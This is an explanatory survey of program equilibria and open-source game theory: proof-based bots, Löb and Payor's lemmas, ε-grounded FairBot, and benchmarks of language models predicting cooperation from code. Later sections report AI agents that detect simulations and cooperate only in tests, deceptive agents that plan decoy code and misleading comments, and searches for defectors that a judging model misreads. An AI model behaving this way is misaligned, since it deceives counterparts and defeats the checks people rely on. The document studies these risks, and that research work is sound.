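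Critch and colleagues described a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the opponent defects", and gave as an easy exercise the claim that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues proved this claim false by showing that DIMCID defects against everyone if it can search through long enough proofs. Suppose there were a short proof that DIMCID defects. Then "if I cooperate, the opponent defects" would also have a short proof, because an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. DIMCID would find that proof and defect. So a short proof that DIMCID defects would make it defect, and by the bounded version of Löb's theorem such a proof exists, whatever the opponent does.

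### When cooperation depends on a failed search

Some outcomes remain undecided because it is much harder to show that a proof search failed than that it succeeded. The proof it found is enough to show success, but showing failure requires ruling out every proof up to the length limit.

Duclaux and colleagues illustrate this with a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD itself, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against DUPOC, it finds none and cooperates. But DUPOC can cooperate in return only if it proves, in at most *k* characters, that a search through all proofs of up to *k* characters fails. Nobody knows whether such a short proof exists. If it does, the proof system can also prove in about *k* characters that it contains no contradiction of length up to about *k*, and whether it can is an open question in logic. The outcomes of nine of the 78 possible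 pairings of twelve programs, including each program with itself, depend on this question.

PrudentBot is affected too. Duclaux and colleagues define a version that uses the same budget for both of its searches. It cooperates with itself and with DUPOC if short proofs of failure exist, and otherwise defects against both. Barasz and colleagues had expected their theorems to hold for bounded programs "with the right parameters", which here would presumably mean giving the search about DefectBot a larger budget.

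A firm choosing a program has reason to prefer one that cooperates because it has found a proof over one that cooperates because its search found none. An opponent needs much less computation to confirm the first program's reason for cooperating.

### A population of eight programs

Even if cooperation is an equilibrium, principals may not reach it. Duclaux and colleagues studied this with eight programs and the payoffs from the delivery firms' game. The programs were CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC, CUPOD and four that run their opponent against fixed test programs. One of these four, TitForTatBot, makes the same move its opponent makes against CooperateBot. Another, OBot, cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.

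They found three groups of equilibria, including ones in which principals pick a program at random with fixed probabilities. Everyone cooperates in the first group, so each principal gets 2, while everyone defects in the second and each gets 0. The third group is a single equilibrium that mixes CooperateBot, OBot and a program called EBot, where both sides cooperate in 11 of 18 encounters and each principal averages 1.5. DUPOC is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and principals always pick it with a probability of at least one ninth.

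In a simulation of which equilibrium a population would reach, programs met at random and became more common when they earned more than average. The simulation was run from 1,000 random mixtures of the eight programs, and all 1,000 populations reached full cooperation. In 955 of them, DUPOC ended up alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, and its share never fell below 15%.

The result was nearly as strong with other sets of programs. It remained 100% with all twelve programs, but fell to 97.5% with only two "troll" programs added, each of which defects against one specific opponent. One troll cooperates with everyone except DUPOC, so it helps defectors and hurts the program that resists them. The result was 95.9% under the assumption that short proofs of failure exist. In the exceptions, DUPOC had become so rare among defectors that it almost never met another copy of itself, and it recovered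 extremely slowly, if at all.

These figures depend on a small, hand-picked set of programs with equal budgets and no penalty for proof search. The programs could also read each other's code in full, and cooperation was harder to sustain when Duclaux and colleagues let them see less of it.

The simulation also leaves out random change. When Patrick LaVictoire announced the FairBot paper on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that CooperateBot could spread by chance through a population of FairBots, since it earns as much as FairBot when everyone cooperates. Defectors could then exploit the population. The commenter argued that PrudentBot wouldn't solve this, because it earns no more than FairBot when everyone cooperates, so FairBot could replace it by chance.

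A defector scores 3 against each CooperateBot and 0 against each DUPOC, while cooperators score 2. A population can therefore drift until two thirds of it are CooperateBots before defecting does better than cooperating. Below that level, the DUPOCs keep defectors from spreading. The simulated populations stayed within this limit, but without random change, nothing would have pushed them past it.

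### The cost of finding a proof

Critch and colleagues define DUPOC as a program that looks for a proof by trying every string of characters in alphabetical order. This keeps the theory simple but makes the program useless in practice, because even an alphabet of ten characters gives 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 characters. Barasz and colleagues list such "intractably long computations" among the reasons their theorems do not yet show that intelligent agents would cooperate.

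Critch and colleagues answer that the theorem holds whatever order the programs search in. If both programs try the known proof of mutual cooperation first, they find it in a fraction of a second and cooperate. This works best when the programs are nearly standard. The proof's details depend on how each firm implemented its program, so more variation between implementations leaves more to search.

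Trying the known proof first also doesn't shorten a failed search, so a program that meets a defector still needs a limit on its search. A program that cooperates only when it has a proof can't be exploited, even if it gives up after trying just 20 likely proofs, but it will fail to cooperate with more programs that would have cooperated.

The search for proofs is also becoming more practical. Duclaux and colleagues got some of their proofs about pairs of programs from a language-model agent that used Lean to check its attempts. Mistakes by such an agent waste time but can't make a program cooperate with a defector, because Lean rejects invalid proofs. However, these proofs were about very small programs.

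In 2022, Critch and colleagues asked whether two DUPOCs could run on an ordinary computer and halt with mutual cooperation, and conjectured that they could. In response, a user of a question-and-answer site for proof software sketched DUPOC for the proof assistant Coq in *How can we formalize a game where each player is a program*. The Lean formalization also contains DUPOC, but the full search is impractical, so Duclaux and colleagues prove that two DUPOCs cooperate, as conjectured, instead of running them. They show that some budget is large enough, but don't calculate how large it has to be.

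### A simpler proof

Critch and colleagues also asked for a proof of Löb's theorem that doesn't need the sentence Ψ. They wanted the whole proof to refer to itself, as a signed document does when it begins "this document", which would bring the mathematics closer to their affidavit. *Open technical problem*, a 2022 forum post, repeated the request. *Löb's Lemma* later made the usual proof easier to follow by separating the steps that use the assumption □X → X.

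The most useful answer so far replaces the theorem. Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, explains a result by James Payor about a group of agents. Let *x* be "everyone in the group cooperates", and call the group trustworthy if □*x* → *x*, meaning that it cooperates if its cooperation is provable. Payor's lemma is that if ⊢ □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, then ⊢ *x*. In other words, if the group cooperates whenever it is provably trustworthy, then it cooperates. The proof takes six lines:

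1. ⊢ *x* → (□*x* → *x*), because a true statement follows from anything.
2. ⊢ □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*), by applying step 1 to provable statements.
3. ⊢ □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, by assumption.
4. ⊢ □*x* → *x*, from steps 2 and 3. The group is trustworthy.
5. ⊢ □(□*x* → *x*), because step 4 is a proof of what is inside the brackets.
6. ⊢ *x*, from steps 3 and 5.

According to *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, establishing group cooperation through Löb's theorem takes about 18 lines. The paper's lemma starts from a different assumption, so it doesn't give the simpler proof of Löb's theorem that Critch and colleagues requested. It also requires agents that cooperate when they can prove that the group is trustworthy, whereas FairBot cooperates when it can prove that the other program will.

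Using Payor's lemma instead of Löb's theorem may matter most for agents that reason with probabilities. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* notes that the lemma relies on only two basic rules about provability, whereas Löb's theorem fails in some theories of how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own beliefs. *Comparing Payor & Löb* also describes the lemma as the more promising basis for a probabilistic version.

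### Neural networks

For a large neural network, the search may fail because no reasonably short proof exists. Duclaux and colleagues see the gap between their small programs and such networks as a major obstacle to applying the theory. They hope that *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a network, will identify features that other agents can reason about.

Critch and colleagues argue that the agents don't have to reason in formal logic. The agents need a language that can express facts about numbers and computations, a way of deriving beliefs from other beliefs, and the ability to represent those derivations and the resources they take. Each of these abilities would make a system that lacked it a more powerful reasoner, so they expect highly general AI systems to have all three.

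An AI system that reasons in ordinary language about whether the other agent will cooperate might well reach the same conclusion as DUPOC, but it wouldn't have the same protection. DUPOC is unexploitable because its proof system never proves a false statement. Reasoning in ordinary language can be wrong, and an opponent can write code or comments designed to mislead the system.

Firms can avoid proving anything about a neural network by keeping it out of the decision. Firm A could let a network plan its routes while a short conventional program decides whether to hand over the road record. Firm B then needs a proof only about the short program. Firm B's own program can be different, which is an advantage over a shared module. As with the module, the short program must also control what the agent sends. Even then, a proof about the code can't establish that the record is accurate or up to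 date. And if Firm A wants the network to judge whether the swap is worth making, Firm B again has to predict what the network will do.

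## The case for running the other agent's program

A firm doesn't have to prove anything about a neural network if it can run the network and see what it does. The simplest program built on this idea runs its opponent and copies the answer:

```
CopyBot(other_program):
    return other_program(CopyBot)
```

The second line means "return whatever the other program returns when it plays against CopyBot". CopyBot works well if only one firm submits it. If Firm B knows that Firm A has submitted CopyBot, it knows it will get 2 by submitting a program that cooperates and 0 by submitting one that defects. But if both firms submit CopyBot, A's program runs B's, which runs A's again, and so on forever, so neither returns an action. Two FairBots escape a similar regress because Löb's theorem guarantees a finite proof that they cooperate, whereas a simulation has to go through every step. Duclaux and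 colleagues regard simulation and proof as "two sides of the same coin", since a completed run demonstrates what a program does, but this endless recursion led them to concentrate on proofs.

### Cooperating now and then without looking

Oesterheld solved the problem in 2018 by adding a small chance of cooperating without running the opponent at all. The program is ε-grounded FairBot, where ε (epsilon) is a probability that the principal chooses:

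```
EpsilonGroundedFairBot(other_program):
    with probability ε:
        return Cooperate
    otherwise:
        return other_program(EpsilonGroundedFairBot)
```

Suppose both firms submit this program with ε = 0.1. Firm A's program has a 10% chance of cooperating immediately. Otherwise it runs B's program, which also has a 10% chance of cooperating immediately and otherwise runs A's program, and so on. The chance of the chain continuing past *n* runs shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last run cooperates, and each run above it copies that move, so the firms' actual programs always cooperate.

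A fixed limit on the number of nested runs would also end the chain, but the first run would then differ from the others. As Cooper and colleagues point out, a program that can rule out being inside a simulation can defect without being copied. With a random stop, every run gets the same input as the real one, so it can't determine how many runs are above it.

To see what Firm B should do, suppose Firm A submits ε-grounded FairBot and B's program cooperates with it with probability *p*. A's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*, because it either cooperates outright or copies a run that cooperates with probability *p*. Firm B gains 3 when A's program cooperates and loses 1 when its own does, so it earns on average:

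3[ε + (1 − ε)*p*] − *p* = 3ε + *p*(2 − 3ε)

If ε is below 2/3, Firm B earns more as *p* rises, so its best reply is to cooperate every time, for a payoff of 2. If ε is exactly 2/3, Firm B gets 2 whatever it does. If ε is higher, it should defect.

A defector earns an average of 3ε when A's program cooperates without running the defector's program, so ε-grounded FairBot can still be exploited. A smaller ε reduces this gain but lengthens the chain of simulations, which averages (1 − ε)/ε runs.

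| ε | Average simulated runs when two such programs meet | Defector's payoff | Firm A's payoff against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.03 | −0.01 |

Each firm's program starts its own chain, so the total computation doubles. In *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) told Oesterheld that the back-and-forth was wasteful. Oesterheld agreed, but suggested that a clever compiler, the software that prepares a program to run, could recognise that the chain only passes "cooperate" upwards and return that answer without running anything. This shortcut works only for opponents whose code the compiler can analyse.

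*A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, describes an attempt to avoid nested runs altogether. Its program edits a copy of the opponent's code, replacing every run of itself with the answer "cooperate", and then checks whether the edited copy can still defect. With this edit, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates on both branches, so the check quickly finds that it can't defect. But two copies of the new program defect against each other. Neither runs the other, so there is nothing to replace, and the check can't determine what the other will do.

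### Tit for tat without a second round

ε-grounded FairBot resembles *tit for tat*, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The innermost run corresponds to the first round, and each run above it corresponds to a later one. Oesterheld showed how to turn other repeated-game strategies into programs for one-shot games between two players, as long as the strategy responds only to the opponent's last move. The programs inherit properties of the strategies. For example, a program is exploitable to the same extent as the strategy it came from.

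ε-grounded FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, as FairBot does. PrudentBot's designers wanted to avoid this, but Oesterheld told Filan that exploiting CooperateBot can backfire. Suppose Firm B tosses a coin to choose between CooperateBot and a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. A program that defects against both gets 3 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1.5, while one that cooperates with both gets 2. Oesterheld accepted that such schemes are rare in programming tournaments, where many entries don't work and a program should try to exploit them. Whether to exploit CooperateBot therefore depends on how careful the principal expects the opponent to be.

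### Programs that act alike

The main attraction of ε-grounded FairBot is that it treats two programs alike if they act alike, even if they differ in programming language, spacing or rules about fuel. It needs only one run of one program to do this. If that program cooperates with probability *p*, copying the result of a single run reproduces *p*, so FairBot doesn't need to estimate it.

Simulation has an advantage over proof when code is hard to understand. DUPOC's search for a proof may fail on tangled code, but tangled code is as easy to run as tidy code. Cooper and colleagues make the same point about large neural networks. Firm A can run B's network without knowing why it cooperates.

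A harder test of robustness is whether programs built on different principles cooperate with each other. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, examined ε-grounded FairBot alongside three programs that search for proofs: DUPOC, CIMCIC and PrudentBot. Suppose Firm A submits ε-grounded FairBot and Firm B submits DUPOC. The argument that they cooperate has four steps:

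1. DUPOC cooperates if there is a proof that A's program cooperates.
2. A's program cooperates if DUPOC does, because it either cooperates outright or copies DUPOC.
3. So if there is a proof that A's program cooperates, it does cooperate.
4. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. DUPOC finds it and cooperates, and A's program does too.

CIMCIC only needs to prove that if it cooperates, the other program will too. When the other program is ε-grounded FairBot, this follows directly from its code, so the argument doesn't need Löb's theorem.

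PrudentBot is harder to pair with ε-grounded FairBot because it cooperates only if its opponent defects against DefectBot, and ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore relaxed the condition so that the opponent must defect against DefectBot with at least some chosen probability. If ε is 0.1, the two programs cooperate when PrudentBot requires a probability of 90% or less. If it requires 95%, PrudentBot defects and ε-grounded FairBot cooperates only a tenth of the time.

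With that change, any two of the four programs cooperate and form an equilibrium if ε is at most 2/3. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. Two firms could therefore choose different methods, not just different code, and still cooperate. This is stronger evidence of robustness than a program's cooperation with reworded copies of itself, although all four programs were designed to reach the same outcome in the same game.

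The note also doesn't account for how much computation the agents need. It treats DUPOC's proof search as unlimited, whereas a real DUPOC has a proof budget. ε-grounded FairBot would have to carry out that search every time it ran DUPOC, so it can't avoid proof search when its opponent relies on it.

### Three or more agents

Running the opponent's program is harder with two opponents. If each program cooperates outright with probability ε = 0.1 and otherwise runs both of the others, each run leads to 1.8 further runs on average, and the tenth level has about 357 runs on average. Cooper and colleagues show that when ε is below one half, the probability that this process ever stops is at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 11% in this example.

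Sometimes a program needs to run only one opponent, chosen at random. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each program can copy that opponent's move, because defecting in response punishes both opponents. But this fails when the punishment has to target a particular player. Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect and take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can punish either of them by taking 3 from one and giving it to the other. If player 1 runs only player 2's program and sees it defect, player 1 can't tell whether player 2 deserves punishment or is punishing player 3.

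Their solution is to make randomness an input. Each program receives a long sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1, and works as follows:

1. It counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. Call this count *T*.
2. If *T* is zero, it acts without running anything.
3. Otherwise, it runs all the programs, including itself, on the same sequence with the first number removed, then with the first two removed, and so on up to *T*.
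4. It chooses its action in response to the whole history of simulated actions.

For example, if ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04, then *T* is 2. Removing the first number gives a simulation in which *T* is 1, and removing the first two gives one in which *T* is 0. Every simulation therefore has a smaller *T* than the program that started it, and they all stop at the same number in the original sequence. Player 1 can now run both opponents and see who defected first.

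The number of runs still grows exponentially with *T*, so the average running time is infinite for small ε even though the process always stops. Most of these runs are duplicates, so if the programs store and reuse each result, the average time becomes finite and grows only as a power of 1/ε.

Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for programs of this kind when all of them receive the same random sequence. The programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives every player strictly more than its minimax payoff, including outcomes in which the players coordinate their random choices. This is close to what Tennenholtz achieved with identical program texts.

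However, the agents must again agree on some things in advance, because their programs need the same source of random numbers, the same ε and the same way of counting rounds. Oesterheld told Filan that programs with slightly different values of ε would still stop, but that the theory of repeated games would no longer describe what they do. The programs in the proof also punish any agent that uses private randomness, even for an innocent purpose such as choosing a password.

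Cooper and colleagues suggest that principals could create shared randomness themselves. Each would put a random string of bits in its program, and the programs would combine the strings into one starting point for the sequence. As long as one principal picks its string at random, the others can't bias the result. But a finite string can produce only finitely many sequences, so there is again a longest possible chain, and therefore a run that can't be inside a simulation. Cooper and colleagues expect this to be hard to exploit when the strings are long, but leave the question to future work.

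### Outcomes lost without shared randomness

Without a shared random sequence, each program runs its simulations on its own random numbers, so two agents may disagree about whether a third has defected. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone takes 14 and leaves the others nothing. Two pirates who both hire lawyers can force a split that gives everyone 9, but a single lawyer is no use against a defector.

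With shared randomness, the other two pirates see the same simulated defection and hire lawyers together. Without it, pirate 1 can defect three quarters of the time while each of the others detects it at most three quarters of the time. They detect it independently, so often only one of them hires a lawyer, and pirate 1 averages 10.75. If the others defect in return instead, pirate 1 still gets 14 from defecting and averages about 10.66. Both averages exceed the 10 that pirate 1 gets from cooperating, so full cooperation isn't an equilibrium without shared randomness.

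Cooper and colleagues prove that no *simulationist* programs can achieve full cooperation among the pirates, under a mild condition about halting. A simulationist program uses the other programs only by running them, and the definition also restricts which opponents it may present in these runs. Without that restriction, a program could learn about B's code indirectly by running B's program against a third program that compares texts.

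The delivery firms lose much less. Cooper and colleagues prove that the folk theorem holds even without shared randomness when payoffs are *additively separable*, meaning that each player's payoff is the sum of a separate effect from each player's action. The firms' payoffs have this form, even if A's record is worth 6 to Firm B, because a firm's gain from receiving a record doesn't depend on whether it gives up its own. Simulation can therefore sustain the equal split of about 2.43 each, as well as mutual cooperation with payoffs of 2 and 5, without a common text or shared random numbers.

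Even in a two-player game, running the other player's program can reward occasional greed when one action changes the value of another. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. Sending the money doubles it to $6, and player 2 can then be greedy and keep everything, or be fair and return $4. Suppose player 1's program runs player 2's once and sends the money if player 2 is fair in that run. If player 2's program is greedy with probability *q*, player 2 earns (1 − *q*)(2 + 4*q*) on average, which is $2.25 when *q* is one quarter, compared with $2 when player 2 is always fair.

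Player 1 can fix this by running the program twice, on independent random numbers, and sending the money only if both runs are fair. Player 2's average becomes (1 − *q*)²(2 + 4*q*), which is highest when *q* is zero. The second run doesn't create a growing chain of simulations here, because player 2 can submit a program that is always fair and never runs player 1's. Programs that follow the scheme based on *T* can't sustain this outcome. Nobody yet knows exactly which outcomes simulationist programs can sustain in general.

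### What a simulation needs

To run B's agent as it will behave in the deal, Firm A needs everything that affects the agent's decision. For an agent built on a language model, this could include the weights, the instructions, the traffic data it reads and any software it consults. Firm B may not want to reveal all of this, and Oesterheld told Filan that agents probably won't see each other's full source code in practice. Firm B could let A's agent send questions to a copy on B's own machines. This protects B's secrets, but it lets Firm B see which questions are tests.

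Errors matter more when the chain of simulations is long. Suppose two ε-grounded FairBots meet and each simulated run has a 1% chance of wrongly returning "defect", perhaps because some data was missing. The runs above it copy the mistake. With ε at 0.1, each program still cooperates about 92% of the time, but with ε at 0.01, it cooperates only about half the time. Lowering ε to protect against defectors therefore makes cooperation more vulnerable to such errors.

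Time limits have a similar effect. The forum post describes a program, BudgetBot, that runs its opponent and copies the result but defects if this takes more than a second. BudgetBot would otherwise cooperate with ε-grounded FairBot, but it may defect because the simulation is too slow. With ε at 0.1, the chain of simulations needs more than 20 runs about 11% of the time. Removing the time limit would be risky, because a badly written or malicious program might never stop.

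The most serious difficulty is that an agent may recognise a simulation and behave well only there. In the forum post's simple example, a program that tests its opponent by running it against CooperateBot is easy to fool, because the opponent can see that it is playing CooperateBot and cooperate just for the test. ε-grounded FairBot avoids this by running the opponent against ε-grounded FairBot itself, as in the real game. But a real agent might still detect the simulation from a wrong clock, a missing internet connection or a shipment that never leaves the warehouse.

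Simulations can deter cheating even if B's agent sometimes recognises them. As with other imperfect checks, B gains by cheating only if A's program cooperates with a defector more than two thirds of the time. If B's agent always defects in the actual deal but recognises a fraction *d* of simulations and cooperates in those, A's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*d*. With ε at 0.1, B's agent would have to recognise more than about 63% of simulations. But firm A can't measure *d* just by running more simulations, because an agent that has recognised a simulation acts exactly like an honest one.

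## The case for letting language models read and judge the code

A programmer who wants to know what some code will do usually reads it. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and code, can now do the same. Firm A could give B's program to a model, ask whether the program will hand over the full road record, and cooperate if the answer is yes. This requires no formal proof, and there is no simulation for B's agent to recognise. The two programs also don't need to be similar.

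### Tournaments before language models

In 2013, a member of LessWrong ran a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* reports that the top three of the 21 entries ignored the source code and chose at random. Luck affected the ranking, because each pair of programs met only once. When a commenter reran the tournament 100 times, the winner came third on average. But the success of the two programs that overtook it is not evidence that cooperation works, because in the original tournament one had cooperated only with three programs that always cooperate, and the other had never cooperated.

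Some entries "read" code by searching for particular words. One program defected against everyone, but its code contained the word "quine", so SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot, which finished last, cooperated with it. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) recounts that a successor tournament in 2014 instead gave programs a safe way to run each other.

### Predicting cooperation from code

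In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measured how well language models read such programs. Their benchmark, SPARC, contains 239 programs that people wrote for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model sees a program's Python code and predicts whether the program will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the programs to find the correct answers.

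They tested the original code and two altered versions. For the "masked" version, they removed the comments and replaced the class names, which often reveal the strategy, with meaningless labels. For the "obfuscated" version, they replaced nearly every name with a meaningless string. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for some of the models.

| Model | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
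|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2 | 47.3 | 41.5 |

The best models lost little accuracy without meaningful names, so they must have relied mainly on the logic of the code. Reasoning before answering mattered much more than names. Without it, Mistral Small did worse than if it had always given the more common answer, which would score at least 50%. Models also did worse on the 85 programs that randomise. Some of those errors may be unavoidable, since such a program can cooperate for ten rounds in one run and defect in the next.

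Accuracy of 84% may be enough for the delivery firms. Suppose Firm A's model correctly passes 84% of cooperative programs and wrongly passes 16% of defectors. A program that always cooperates then earns Firm B 3 × 0.84 − 1 = 1.52 on average, while a defector earns 3 × 0.16 = 0.48. The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones should do better. However, the questions in SPARC are about an opponent whose behaviour is fixed. In the firms' deal, B's program may respond to what A's program does, which makes prediction harder.

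### Programs that models write for each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents running on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each agent described a strategy in words and then turned it into a Python function. The two functions played ten rounds of a game. Each agent then saw the other's code and the results, and wrote a new function. A run consisted of ten such matches, and each pairing of agents played ten runs.

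During a match, each function received the other's current code as text and could search it. The model that wrote the function had seen only the code from the previous match, so it could judge how the opponent had played but had to leave any inspection of the new code to its function. In a one-shot deal with a model as the judge, by contrast, the model would read the program it was about to face.

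The agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Some agents were told only to maximise their score. A second group was also told to cooperate where possible and not to deceive, and a third was also told to deceive where it helped.

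All three types generally scored best against the cooperative agents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the exploitation as moderate, and the deceptive agents did not score much more than their opponents. These payoff comparisons don't show how often the programs cooperated.

Another model, GPT-4o, classified the strategies. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's previous program and sometimes copied parts of it. Deceptive agents tried most often to exploit a weakness, and only they regularly wrote code meant to mislead. Purely self-interested agents mixed defence with exploitation. After the first match, only 9.9% of strategies showed no reaction to the opponent's previous strategy.

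The functions inspected their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the functions also became simpler as agents replaced code analysis with variants of tit for tat. Agents that can respond to past moves have less need to read code. The delivery firms' agents have no past moves to respond to, so this decline doesn't imply that reading code would be useless to them.

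Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated a population in which types of agent with above-average scores became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was one of deceptive agents. In the Coin Game, the purely self-interested agents took over.

A smaller experiment tested whether independently written programs would cooperate. Two agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each wrote a program meant to cooperate with similar programs, without first seeing the other's code. The programs then played 20 rounds. Over ten runs, they cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and after a round of mutual cooperation they cooperated 305 times out of 306. A test for identical code would normally have failed here. But both agents had the same instructions, which suggested tit for tat as a fallback, so the programs may have cooperated partly in response to earlier moves.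 These programs could examine each other's code, but *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that a signal of similarity alone can induce language models to cooperate.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, independently used o4-mini to rewrite one player's program in response to the other's code. The program pairs quickly reached the best outcome in three simple coordination games, but their results were unstable in a harder task, collecting food on a grid. The players' interests were aligned in all these games, so neither had a reason to mislead the other.

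### Strategies in plain English

Glass argues that if a program sends its opponent's code to a language model and acts on the model's summary, the program's decision depends mainly on the summary. The Open-Strategy Dictator Game therefore has each player submit a strategy in ordinary language instead of code, and all players can see every strategy. One player, the *dictator*, has 60 units and either shares them equally with the other player, the *recipient*, or takes them all. A language model reads both strategies and decides what the dictator's strategy requires.

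Each pair of players meets twice, with the roles swapped. Glass values an amount *v* at ln(1 + *v*), so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Over the two meetings, each player gets 6.87 if both share and 4.11 if both take. If only one shares, that player gets 3.43 and the other gets 7.55. These payoffs have the same order as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The main tournament had nine strategies, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. One strategy always shares, one always takes, and the other seven depend on the recipient's document. Mirror, for example, shares with a recipient if and only if that recipient would share with Mirror. Another strategy, Universalizability, shares with any strategy whose copies would share with each other. When Mirror is the dictator and Universalizability the recipient, the judge has to work through these steps:

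1. Mirror shares if Universalizability would share with it.
2. Universalizability would share with Mirror if two copies of Mirror would share with each other.
3. Each copy of Mirror shares if the other does. Both sharing and both taking are consistent with this rule.
4. The judge must choose between them. Claude Opus 4.6 compared Mirror to tit for tat and chose sharing, so Mirror shares.

Two FairBots face a similar circularity, but Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate. Mirror's text doesn't settle whether it cooperates. Glass defends the judge's choice as what such a strategy's author probably intended, but accepts that the choice depends on the judge as well as the strategy.

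This would be a problem if two firms used different models that resolved the circle differently. To test how much the choice of judge mattered, Glass had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 repeat all 81 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 and Claude Fable 5 agreed with it on 78. All three models agreed on 76. The other five decisions were borderline, such as whether a strategy was too generous to selfish players.

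All seven conditional strategies took from the player that always takes. Both players shared in 15 of the 21 pairs of different conditional strategies. The documents have different rules and wording, so cooperation didn't depend on the players having the same text. But Glass chose the strategies to represent different types, so 15 out of 21 is not an estimate of how often strategies by unconnected authors would cooperate.

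All six failures involve the strategy Cooperation Coalition, the strategy Chivalry, or both. Cooperation Coalition takes from selfish strategies and from any strategy that is generous to them, including the one that always shares. Chivalry treats each recipient as that recipient would treat a player that always shares. It therefore takes from Cooperation Coalition, which counts any strategy that won't share with it as selfish. Both strategies aim to support cooperation, but they disagree about whom to punish, so they take from each other even when the judge reads both correctly.

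Mirror finished first with 59.06 points, just ahead of Cooperation Coalition with 59.01. Always sharing scored 48.08, and always taking scored 40.43. Glass also modelled populations in which successful strategies became much more common. About 80% of random starting mixtures ended with Mirror, Cooperation Coalition and Conditional Cooperator in equal proportions. The rest ended in a mixture where Chivalry protected the strategy that always shares. Cooperation was nearly universal in both outcomes.

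### Code written to mislead

The obfuscated version of SPARC removes helpful names, but a dishonest author can add misleading ones. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) found that misleading names can make models confidently give wrong answers, and warns that harmless-looking names could hide malicious code. Firm A can reduce this risk by deleting comments and replacing names before its model reads B's program. On SPARC, this lowered o4-mini's score by only 3.4 percentage points. Other disguises, such as rearranging the order in which a program appears to do things, are harder to remove. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) found that models predicted the output of Java programs less accurately when the code was obfuscated without changing its behaviour.

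The deceptive agents in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment came closest to testing this danger. One of them planned a Coin Game program that would predict the opponent's next move and choose the best reply. To hide this, it planned to include a decoy function that looked like a simple rule for chasing coins, along with comments calling the program a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". To detect the deception, a reader would have had to notice that the decoy hardly ever chose the move. But the program it submitted had no decoy or comments, and it did nothing to hide the code that predicted the opponent's move. The example shows that a model can plan a deception, but it doesn't test whether another model would detect it.

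The Open-Strategy Dictator Game rules out false descriptions, because the judge applies the same document that the other players see. In a real deal, Firm B could publish a cooperative strategy and run a different one. Glass acknowledges that misrepresented strategies would change how the game works.

Firm B could also search for a defector that Firm A's model misreads. The estimate that a defector would earn only 0.48 assumed that errors are random. If Firm B can use the same model, it can test thousands of defecting programs in private and submit one that the model misreads every time, for a payoff of 3. Firm A could keep its choice of model secret or consult several models, but these measures help less if the models make the same mistakes. Neither experiment tested such a search.

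### Acting without a guarantee

Unlike a formal proof, a language model's answer is only evidence. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not use formal verification, and they left open whether code written by language models can meet machine-checked standards of safety.

Whether Firm A should accept evidence without proof depends on the stakes. Suppose a fraction *p* of the programs that pass its model's check will cooperate. If Firm A cooperates with all of them, it earns 2*p* − (1 − *p*) on average, which is better than the 0 it would get from mutual defection when *p* is above one third. If Firm A lost 100 instead of 1 by giving a record to a defector, *p* would have to be above 98%.

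## The case for cooperating with agents that are similar enough

Firm A can have evidence about B's agent without reading its code or running it. If the two agents usually reach the same decisions, what A's agent decides is evidence of what B's agent will decide. Many agents already run on the same model, or on models trained on much of the same data. The exact-code test would reject most of them because their instructions differ, but they may still be similar enough for cooperation to be worthwhile.

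### Superrationality

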